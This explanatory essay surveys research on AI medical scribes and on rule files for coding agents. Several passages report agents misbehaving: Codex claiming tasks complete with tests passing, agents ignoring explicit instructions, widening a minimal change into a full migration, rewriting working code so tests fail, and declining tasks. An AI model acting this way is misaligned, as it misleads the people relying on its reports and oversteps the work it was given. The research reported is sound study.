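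The patients were fictitious, which may have made the doctors less careful, and the doctors were working on messages rather than notes. A doctor who signs a note has usually met the patient that day and may remember enough to spot an invented symptom. Omissions are harder to spot because, as Biro, Handley and colleagues point out, the doctor can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to recall a missing one. Five of the Toronto doctors said they remembered patients less well after they stopped writing their own notes. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, says that people generally retain information better if they produce it themselves than if they only read it. Scribes may therefore weaken the memory that doctors need to check the scribes' notes.

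The review *For the record* cites a much better result, in which clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked them. Those notes may have been easier to correct than ones written by a language model, because a misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, while a language model tends to write fluently whether or not the content is true. Thorough checking also takes time. The same review reports a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half for 20 patients. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations, which found that AI-drafted messages can also add editing work instead of saving it.

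### Edits as evidence

Every signed note leaves a record of what the doctor changed, so a hospital could compare drafts with final notes to find recurring corrections, such as one drug name that doctors keep replacing with another. This would be like comparing AI results with signed radiology reports, except that a note contains dozens of statements instead of one conclusion.

At Davis, the scribe's vendor calculated the share of each note that doctors kept. It divided the number of words they added, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note, and subtracted the result from one. The typical doctor changed 9 per cent of the words, but averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Doctors left 14.9 per cent of the notes unedited. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an Australian trial in which clinicians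 accepted 58 per cent of notes without modification. Neither figure measures how many of the unedited notes were correct.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors. In a 400-word draft, a doctor who changes "left" to "right" may prevent an operation on the wrong knee, but the vendor's measure records a change of 0.25 per cent. The same measure records 11 per cent if the doctor deletes 40 words of harmless small talk.

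In the Davis figures, the ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4 per cent of the words, about four times as many as the family doctors, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Some of the family doctors' drafts scored less than half marks. The specialists were apparently rewriting notes in which they found nothing wrong, though the numbers are small and the edited notes were not necessarily the rated ones. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* often complained about length and style, which would lead to edits of this kind. Other edits add something the doctor chose not to say aloud, which no scribe could have recorded, such as the Toronto doctor's remark about the lump.

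An unedited passage can also mislead, because an error the doctor overlooked counts as correct, as it does in signed radiology reports. The message simulation suggests there may be many such errors. A vendor that trained its next model on signed notes would train it to repeat them.

Access is another difficulty. Davis depended on the vendor for the measure and, because of technical problems, obtained it for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Five of the six products that the Toronto doctors used did not connect to the medical record, so doctors copied the draft into it and often finished editing there. The vendor then has the draft and the clinic has the final note, and neither can compare them without the other. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that the models are proprietary, which leaves outsiders to judge a scribe by its output. Purchase contracts that required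 vendors to give hospitals every draft would help.

A hospital that had both the draft and edited versions of its notes could ask doctors to label a small sample of their edits as errors, style or additions, and have someone else check some unedited notes against the recording. The Davis rating form took a median of 38 seconds per note, so labelling could be quick too. But most of the Davis doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, even though they had volunteered and were reminded repeatedly.

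### Who is responsible for the errors that remain

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) argues that relying on doctors to review AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. This recommendation assumes that doctors who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of systems whose workings they can't see. The article gives the example of a thyroid nodule that a doctor judges harmless and an AI tool flags as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but if the doctor overrides it and is wrong, the patient is treated late and the doctor may be liable.

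Ontario's auditor found that accuracy had counted for only 4 per cent of a vendor's score, and that a scribe could score zero for it and still win approval. CP24 (2026) reported that when asked about the audit, Stephen Crawford, the minister in charge of procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions. The auditor recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would make clear who had approved a faulty note, but doctors in the message simulation missed two thirds of the faulty drafts even though researchers had asked them to review the drafts.

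Developers have little reason to publish safety data. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) attributes this partly to regulation, because many scribes fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. England is stricter. In April 2025, its health service told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen is probably the best reply to the BMJ article, although it was not written as one. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises its argument: a doctor's review can protect patients if the doctor has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. On this view, review fails when hospitals ask for it without providing these conditions. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro add that AI-written notes should be compared with ordinary notes, which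 tired doctors also get wrong. Doctors also want to keep the role. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99 per cent said that physicians should have final authority over AI recommendations.

The reply concedes much of the BMJ article's case, because a doctor with 20 notes to sign often lacks the time to correct them and may lack the knowledge. The doctors in the simulation had full authority and an easy way to rewrite the messages, but that wasn't enough. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a compromise by a scholar named Price, who would give clinicians limited, clearly defined checking duties for now and later require proof that AI systems work without constant supervision.

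Duties for checking AI scribes' notes could depend on the type of error. The doctor was in the room and so is well placed to notice when a draft leaves out a patient's weight loss. But a scribe that confuses combination pills will probably do so in every clinic that uses it, and its vendor could detect the problem by reading it a list of drug names.

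## Programmers' rule files: writing corrections down for coding agents

A programmer can write a correction down once and have it apply to later work, while a doctor whose AI scribe keeps confusing the same two pills has to correct each note. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps, load a text file of standing instructions when they start. Programmers keep this rule file with their code, much of which is public on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Anyone can read the corrections in those public files, including the companies that make the agents.

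*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a programmer's rules. At the start of each session, it reads a file called CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. It reads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders when it works in those subfolders. The language model receives the rules as text along with the programmer's request. The rules don't change the model itself, and nothing confirms that the agent has followed them unless the programmer sets up a separate check.

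Several other agents use a file called AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignores unless CLAUDE.md imports it. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 GitHub projects that had received code from AI agents and found rule files in 66.2 per cent of the more popular half and 50.2 per cent of the rest. Some projects had several, and these sometimes conflicted. Dawarich, an app that records its users' location history, has an AGENTS.md that prescribes one program for checking code format and a CLAUDE.md that prescribes another.

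Some rules clearly respond to a past mistake. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) reproduces part of the rule file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, including the line "NEVER use npm run compile to compile TypeScript files". An agent that has learned from other projects would naturally choose this command, but this project already compiles its code continuously in the background, so the command may trigger an unnecessary full rebuild. A rule collected in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to use a particular tool to generate a visual theme and adds "do NOT just output XML type text for tool-call". Whoever wrote that rule had very likely seen an agent do this.

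Teaching slides from UT Austin advise programmers to move repeated corrections into the rule file and to ask the agent to record the new rules. A rule usually gives the remedy but leaves out what went wrong, how often, and with which model. The Lion Air captain's log entry, by contrast, listed symptoms but left out the action that had worked.

### Why programmers change their rules

Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules from 83 public projects whose owners said they had built them with AI. They also surveyed 99 practitioners, and 77.8 per cent said they changed their rules to correct AI errors. Nearly half said they created rule files by adding rules only when the AI made a mistake.

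In the projects' histories, however, few changes to the rules seem to have been corrections. Cai and colleagues found 1,540 changes and could determine the reason for 504. Of those, 32 (6.3 per cent) were corrections, while 29.2 per cent extended the rules to new parts of the project or new features of the tool, and 26.6 per cent added background information.

Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers remember frustrating errors better than routine additions. That may be true, but the figures could differ even with perfect memory, because the survey figure is a share of people and the figure from the histories is a share of changes. The 1,540 changes came from 55 projects, an average of 28 each. If 6.3 per cent of changes are corrections, and they fall at random, someone who makes 28 changes has an 84 per cent chance of making at least one correction. This doesn't fully explain the difference,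 because the survey question was about "primary triggers", and a single correction among 28 changes would hardly count as one.

The histories also probably undercount corrections. A change counted as explained only if three language models agreed that it matched either another file changed at the same time or the programmer's note describing the update. A rule about a new folder passes easily if the programmer creates the folder in the same update. A correction usually follows a chat with the agent, which the project's history doesn't include. The true share of corrections would be 69 per cent if all 1,036 unexplained changes were corrections, and 2 per cent if none were. The histories therefore can't show that the survey respondents were wrong.

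Cai and colleagues conclude that developers typically correct errors by adding prohibitions. This result comes partly from their method, because they classed a change as a correction if it introduced a prohibition or came with a note about a fix. Under that definition, a correction with positive wording, such as "Always use 'docker compose' command instead of docker-compose", could easily end up in another category, and a prohibition copied from a template could count as a correction even if the agent had never made the mistake. They also found that developers added 22 of the 32 corrections as new rules instead of editing old ones. That finding doesn't have this problem, though it is based on few cases.

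### What happens to the code afterwards

Cai and colleagues also measured whether a project's code followed a rule more often after someone added or edited it. They chose 160 changes to rules that a simple script could check, such as where to put a file. A language model judged up to five updates to the project before each change and five after it. Average compliance rose from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent.

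Many of the rules did not exist during the "before" period, so the first figure means that about half the relevant work already met the new rule's requirements. Compliance rose from 33 to 98 per cent for rules about which software packages to use, but only from 34 to 40 per cent for rules about documentation.

These figures show that the code and the rules came to agree more closely, which could happen without the agent obeying anything. A programmer annoyed enough to write a rule may also correct the existing code by hand, or may reorganise the project first and then describe the new arrangement in the rule file. Compliance was highest, at 76 per cent, in the update that changed the rule. One would expect this in either case, and also if the agent had read the new rule and done the work before the programmer saved both together. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these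 explanations apart, and don't claim that the rules caused the improvement.

### Following a rule and solving a task

Experiments can distinguish between the explanations by giving an agent the same task with and without a rule. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) describes tasks in which all the project's existing code did something one way and the researchers wanted it done another way. Agents made the desired choice in none of 60 runs without a rule, and in all 60 runs with a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Showing the agent an example of the desired code was less effective than stating the rule, working in only 38 of 60 runs in a related experiment.

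McMillan tested a rule that required Claude Code to begin every function, a small named unit of code, with a marker comment. Without the rule, the agent never wrote the marker. With it, compliance didn't detectably depend on whether the rule file had 25 lines or 500, or on where in the file the rule appeared. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function in a session. This suggests that agents may neglect a rule towards the end of a long job, though McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis and the decline wasn't steady.

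*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rule files help agents solve more tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real problems in well-known Python projects, and 138 tasks from lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own rule files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests. Across four combinations of agent and model, the success rate was an average of 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files. With files that the agents had generated, it was 0.5 points lower on one set of tasks and 2 points lower on the other. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

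The files had a clearer effect on cost. The generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 to 23 per cent, and the developers' files raised it by as much as 19 per cent. The agents did respond to the files, using a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which costs money whether or not it leads to a better solution.

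*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of improvement. Khatri ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. With the projects' rule files, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3 to 55.6 per cent and Codex's fell from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but Khatri also examined the attempts that nearly succeeded. In one, the agent should have renewed an access token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. The agents mostly lacked the skill to design the right solution, and no fact in the rule files would have made up for that.

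One of Khatri's projects had a rule file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covered only five tasks, so this too could be chance, but it shows how a rule could save a programmer time without affecting the success rate.

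The results on compliance and on success are therefore compatible, because a benchmark's tests check whether the bug is gone and usually pass whichever package manager the agent used. *Precedent or Intent?* shows this within one experiment. Of 240 runs, with and without guidance, 238 passed the tests, although the runs without guidance never followed the convention the researchers wanted. A team that cares about its conventions would consider the runs without guidance failures even when they passed the tests.

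### Random rules and prohibitions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains. They ran Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts, which left room for rules to make a difference. It solved 50 per cent without rules, and 63.8 per cent with either a carefully chosen set of rules or three rule files drawn at random from GitHub. Rules intended for other kinds of programming also helped, as did rules with their sentences shuffled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any instructions at all makes the agent work more carefully.

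None of the seven sets of rules, taken individually, was significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues rely on all seven beating the baseline, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every set would look better than it was. Their other experiments suggest that it did score low by chance.

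| Tasks | Solved without rules | Solved with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 58 tasks, single baseline run | 50.0% | 56.9–63.8% |
| 58 tasks, baseline averaged over three runs | 60.3% | 59–67% |
| 35 tasks, set of 18 chosen rules | 68.6–74.3% | 65.7% |

Most of the gain disappears against the averaged baseline, and in the last experiment the agent did slightly better without rules. Random rules may have matched the chosen ones because neither had much effect, which would agree with Gloaguen and Khatri.

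Zhang and colleagues tested the 18 rules individually by removing each in turn and repeating the 35 tasks. The three rules that seemed to help were all prohibitions. Without "do not refactor unrelated code", which forbids reorganising code that has nothing to do with the task, the agent solved seven fewer tasks. It solved three fewer without the rule against installing new packages, and two fewer without the rule against changing unrelated files. The four rules that seemed to do harm all told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style.

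The pattern makes sense, because an agent that already knows how to program may gain little from general advice but could still benefit from a limit on a bad habit. However, only the rule about unrelated code had an individually significant effect, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the testing of 18 rules. Two other prohibitions made no clear difference. When Zhang and colleagues applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent could normally solve, the rule against new packages was among the worst, with four failures where chance would produce about two. The study gives programmers a reason to try prohibitions first, but it doesn't show that other rules are useless. It also measured only whether the agent solved each task, so a rule about code style could have worked as intended and still counted as harmful.

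### Turning rules into checks

Sharma's program ContextCov enforces rules instead of relying on the agent to remember them. It splits a rule file into separate rules, and a language model rewrites each one so it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then writes a small program to check each rule. Some of these programs inspect the finished code, and others intercept commands before they run. An agent that tries the forbidden compile command in Visual Studio Code gets an error message quoting the rule and suggesting what to do instead.

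Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks. With an ordinary rule file, 67 per cent of the agent's solutions broke no rules, compared with 88.3 per cent with the checks. The comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the result, so the agent could revise its work until it passed.

The benchmark's own tests are a fairer measure. On them, the agent solved 172 tasks with the checks and 159 without. The improvement was statistically significant but uneven: the agent solved 14 more tasks in two of the 12 projects and one fewer across the other ten. The extra chances to revise don't seem to explain the improvement. Sharma also tried a language model as a reviewer, with the same limit of five rounds of feedback, and the agent solved 157 tasks and broke more rules than it did with no feedback. Specific, reliable error messages seem to have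 been more useful than general criticism.

Enforcement also makes a badly worded rule more harmful, because an agent can ignore a mistaken sentence in a rule file but can't run a command that the software has blocked. When people checked a sample of the violations that ContextCov had found in existing code, about one in six was a false positive. ContextCov is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers everywhere, even if the rule's author meant it for only one folder.

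Many rules can't become reliable checks. Cai and colleagues asked three language models whether a simple script could verify each of 1,077 new or edited rules, and all three answered yes for only 275. Also, a language model generated Sharma's rules from the projects' existing documentation, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on corrections that programmers write after an error, like the rule about visual themes.

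*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gives a reason to use checks where a mistake would be serious. Its author gave four agents a rule file about security and concluded that it worked only as advice, which each agent interpreted in its own way. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, Codex, lost a third of its score, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported the task complete and all tests passed. The author had planned to compare the rule file with an enforced barrier, but a scripting error applied the barrier to the runs that were meant to go without it.

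### From complaints to tests

A company could start learning about its agent's errors by reading public rule files, but most of the rules would be no use to it. Zhang and colleagues sorted 25,532 rules from GitHub and found that 64.9 per cent concerned a particular project, such as where it keeps a password, so the developer of a general model could not build them in. Only 3 per cent were general restrictions like "do not modify unrelated files". Rules also rarely describe the failure behind them, so the company would still have to reconstruct what the agent had done.

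Records of conversations between programmers and agents contain the missing failures. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. A language model searched for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and a second pass discarded nearly half for lack of evidence. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 per cent genuine.

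In 38 per cent of the episodes, the agent had violated an explicit instruction. One developer asked for a minimal change to let one database column accept empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 10 per cent, the agent had gone beyond its task, which Zhang's most helpful rule forbids. Violated instructions made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints became less frequent overall, so agents weren't necessarily breaking more instructions. Tang and colleagues think that training may reward working code more than obedience to instructions, because working code is easier to measure.

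*SWE-chat* (2026) presents a public collection of sessions in which complaints are labelled as corrections, rejections of the agent's work, or reports that something is broken. By September 2026 the collection covered 707 projects. Researchers could turn a labelled complaint into a test case by giving a new model the same request, with the project's files as they stood at the time, and checking whether it makes the same mistake. Tang and colleagues propose feeding episodes from live sessions into benchmarks in this way, and regard Claude Code's /insights command as an early step. Their study describes the complaints but doesn't turn them into a test. It also can't show whether later models corrected particular errors, because most of the sessions didn't record which model the developer was using.

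Conversation records also omit errors that people work around without complaining. A developer who corrects a small mistake in the editor leaves no complaint for Tang's method to find, just as the nurses who fetched missing supplies themselves left no report for their managers. A good rule has the same effect, because a developer has no reason to complain when the agent follows it. A company that studied only complaints could conclude that it had fixed an error when thousands of rule files were suppressing it.

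Removing the rule would reveal such an error. *Precedent or Intent?* compared agents on the same task with and without the rule, and the runs without it showed what the agents did by default. A company could do this with popular rules from public projects and repeat the runs on each new model. If the agent no longer makes the mistake without the rule, the company has evidence that the error has been fixed. *Harness-IF* (2026), a published test of how well coding agents follow instructions, already has part of what this would require. It draws on a library of 642 rules, each labeled by whether it matches or opposes what agents do unprompted. But the test is designed to measure whether agents obey a rule when it is present, so an agent could score well and still make the mistake without the rule.

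The best time to collect a test case is when the programmer writes the rule, because the failed attempt is still on the screen. In Cai's survey, 72 per cent of practitioners said they had AI generate rules and then refined them. An agent that drafts a rule could also offer to save the request, the faulty code and the model version with it, and ask whether the programmer wants to send them to the model's developer.

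## When written corrections outlast the errors they were written for

A rule that corrects a coding agent's mistake stays in the rule file until somebody deletes it, even if newer models no longer make the mistake. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public GitHub projects. The number of instructions in a rule file rose by an average of 226 per cent over the file's lifetime, but a minority of files that grew enormously pull that average up. The median file gained about 19 per cent, and about a quarter of the projects ended with fewer instructions than they started with.

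About two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, which removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions at once. The rewritten files then typically began to grow again. Programmers removed the rest in smaller deletions, and the older an instruction was, the less likely they were to delete it.

### Why old rules survive

Chakrabarti argues that old rules persist because people forget why they exist. Someone who remembers the original mistake can judge whether the rule still matters, but anyone else would have to test it. Removing one rule at a time may not settle the question, because two rules can prevent the same error, which then returns only when both are removed. The median file ends up with 39 instructions, and testing every combination of them would take about 550 billion experiments, so it is much easier to leave an old rule in place.

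A simple model shows what forgetting does to a file. Let *a* be a rule's age, counted in commits (saved sets of changes) that touched the file. Suppose the chance that anyone still recalls the reason is e^(−ba), where *b* is the rate of forgetting. Suppose also that someone who does recall it has a fixed chance *s*, at each commit, of finding the rule unnecessary and deleting it. The chance of deletion at age *a* is then

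h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

and the share of rules that survive to that age is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)). Chakrabarti's estimates from the project histories are b = 0.222 and s = 0.072. The chance of recall therefore halves every 3.1 commits, because ln 2 ÷ 0.222 = 3.1.

| Age in commits | Chance that someone recalls the reason | Chance of deletion at that commit | Rules still in the file |
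|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 74.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 74.5% |

The chance that a rule is deleted falls so quickly from 5.8 per cent per commit that 74.5 per cent of rules are never deleted. If it stayed at 5.8 per cent, fewer than half the rules would survive 12 commits and almost none would last. A team that adds four rules at every commit would keep about three of the four permanently, so it would have about 300 after 100 commits.

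This projection leaves out the wholesale rewrites, which remove many of these rules. Chakrabarti also inferred forgetting from the pattern of deletions, without measuring what anyone remembered. The same pattern could arise without forgetting if programmers quickly deleted the bad rules and kept the good ones. This explanation fit the data much worse under one statistical method but only somewhat worse under another. A rule's author was 1.33 times as likely as other people to delete it, which also suggests that memory matters. However, authors may just feel freer to delete their own work.

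### Writing down the reason

If forgetting is the problem, a note giving the reason for each rule should help. Only 0.9 per cent of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Chakrabarti tested whether such notes help using IFEval, a set of writing tasks whose requirements software can check, such as using no commas. One AI model maintained a list of rules for a second model, which wrote the text. The maintainer could not see the requirements. After each round it received only a vague complaint, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences, and could then add or delete rules. It had no memory of earlier rounds.

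In one version, the maintainer could attach a note to each rule for later rounds. The writing model never saw these notes. One rule required the word "wilderness" exactly five times, and its note recorded that an earlier response had failed because it used the word only twice. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the lists without notes averaged 6.6 rules when about 2.2 would have been enough, an excess of 211.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the lists with notes.

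Responses met 44.0 per cent of the hidden requirements with both the shorter and the longer lists. They met 85.6 per cent when the writing model received the original instructions. The successful notes recorded the failure, a guess at its cause, what would disprove the guess and which explanations the maintainer had already ruled out. In a shorter experiment, free-form notes lost almost all of the benefit. Notes borrowed from unrelated tasks kept the lists just as short, but the responses then met fewer requirements, so a short list isn't necessarily well maintained.

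Chakrabarti ran the 51-round experiment only once, with the same requirements and writing model throughout, so it can't show whether notes help people retire a rule after a model upgrade. In a small test on 11 real rule files, one model reconstructed the reasons for the rules from each project's history and another pruned the files. The second model removed 17.1 per cent of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0 per cent when it didn't. Agents using the files pruned with reasons also followed more of the projects' rules, 44.2 per cent compared with 37.6, according to two AI judges.

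### Replaying old failures

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) removed past corrections and repeated the tasks that had gone wrong. The study used a personal collection of documents and scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork, which three AI agent tools edited every day. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 failures over about six weeks, with a policy of adding a written rule or an automatic check for any mistake that might recur.

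In 18 days, the rules grew from 4,921 to 17,366 words. A size limit shortened the main rule file, but much of the text moved into other files. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then cut the total length by about a third, and it grew by 27 per cent over the next three weeks.

For the replay, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five past failures, made two copies of the collection as it stood just before each fix, and applied the fix to only one copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, then attempted the original task three times in each copy.

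| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving an outdated count in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing uncommitted notes with a reset command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
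| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined |

The outdated counts were the only failure that returned. When the agent added a new task guide, it did not update the guide count given elsewhere. The automatic check rejected its changes and listed the incorrect lines, and the agent corrected them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi attributes such errors to documents falling behind a changing project, not to a habit of the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the software around a model. Parts that compensate for the model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but parts that organise the work may not.

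The agent completed the other three tasks without repeating the old mistake, which suggests that some corrections do outlast their errors. However, only the test about the reversed decision removed a written rule and gave the agent a chance to break it. In the em-dash test, a written ban remained in both copies and may have prevented the mistake. In the reset test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the block was never triggered.

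Three runs are also very few, since a failure that occurred 63 per cent of the time would still produce three clean runs about once in 20 attempts. And the original mistakes came from other models or another agent tool, so an upgrade may not be what removed them. Two older Sonnet models wrote an em-dash in two of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and a Google model wrote none in 12, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

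The fifth test failed because an accumulated rule other than the one being tested told agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The agent read the real date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines in the copied files looked imminent, and it declined all six runs.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a much larger removal, in which the company deleted more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted instruction told the agent to write no comments in code by default, because older models' comments were often wrong, but it also suppressed comments that complicated code needed. The newer version tells the agent to match the surrounding code. Anthropic says some of the old guidance was there to prevent disasters such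 as deleted files. Coding evaluations may reveal little about such rare accidents.

### When a rule makes no difference

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests archiving written rules that no longer change the outcome when a new model arrives. But a rule can also make no difference because it never worked. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the time-estimate task and overestimated badly in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it. Archiving that rule as obsolete would hide an error that still needs a better correction.

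Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Gain* using skills, which are reusable written guides that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. They compared how four models performed with and without each skill. Retiring every skill that made little difference would have discarded more than half of those where the model failed with or without the skill. Wang and colleagues would instead retire a skill only if the model performs well without it and there is evidence that it helps some other model on the same task, since otherwise the task may be too easy to test the skill.

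On a separate benchmark, deleting the 18 skills that the new method retired caused no detectable loss, whereas deleting every skill caused a loss of 19.1 percentage points. The policy based on differences also caused no detectable loss, so the benchmark doesn't show that agents perform better under the new method. The new method's advantage is that it doesn't record an unsolved problem as solved.

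The results also depended on the model. For 37 per cent of skills, at least one of the four models could do without the skill while another could not. A company that retires a correction for its strongest model should therefore test a cheaper model separately before removing the correction there too. Testing a skill once on each of three different tasks led to fewer wrong decisions than testing it three times on the same task (11.4 per cent compared with 16.1). Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays used one task per failure, so varying the task would have made better use of the same number of runs.

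### Agents that follow outdated rules

An unnecessary rule may only take up space, but one that has become false can mislead the agent. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a search of rule files in 356 projects, using a tool designed for ordinary documentation. In 23.0 per cent of the projects, the tool found references to code that apparently no longer existed. The thyroid-test alert in Boston had also gone out of date without anyone noticing.

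Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when a rule file conflicts with the code. They built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might prescribe a simple print command for status messages where the code used a logging system. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each added a feature to every project twice and followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices.

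Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the rule file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a document can't take control of the agent. The same training gives an outdated rule priority over the current code.

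Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow existing code over documentation and to report every inconsistency. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4 per cent of their choices, reported conflicts in all 160 runs and stopped rewriting working code. But the file was the outdated source in every project. When a team is replacing an old convention, the rule file is current and the code is outdated. Agents in *Precedent or Intent?* followed the rule in that situation, but the added sentence would probably make them copy the old code.

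A wrong rule can be worse than no rule. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents code that showed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents to avoid rounding errors. Agents chose the better practice in 33 per cent of decisions when they had only the code, and in every decision when a written standard agreed with the code. When the standard prescribed the worse practice, they never chose the better one. Deleting a wrong standard would therefore help, but correcting it would help more.

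These conflicts were artificial, but *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used three outdated lines from real projects, all of which had survived later edits to their files. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Another named an old folder in the steps for adding a component, and the third gave the former location of a piece of code. In 732 runs, two Claude models fixed bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted.

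| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path: line left as it was | Line corrected | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. No task required the code in the last row, which is probably why that line did no harm. After someone deleted the steps for adding a component, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the way the project was organised.

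Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 7.8 actions per run with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. It also took 7.8 when the command was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat the difference as exploratory, and they found no clear increase in actions for the smaller model or for the other two lines. Two extra actions are a small increase, but they may recur in every later session that needs the command.

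The test command could also fail without the agent noticing, because the agents usually shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. It later ran real tests, but a less persistent agent could have stopped after that first check.

### Whether agents report or repair them

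In Mehtiyev's experiment, agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and found the right one in 130 of them, usually within a few actions. They mentioned the outdated line in their final reply in only 21 runs and never suggested correcting it, and no agent edited a rule file. Like the nurses who borrowed linen from another unit, the agents finished the job without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers had asked them only to fix a bug, so this is their default behaviour and doesn't show that they would refuse to repair the file.

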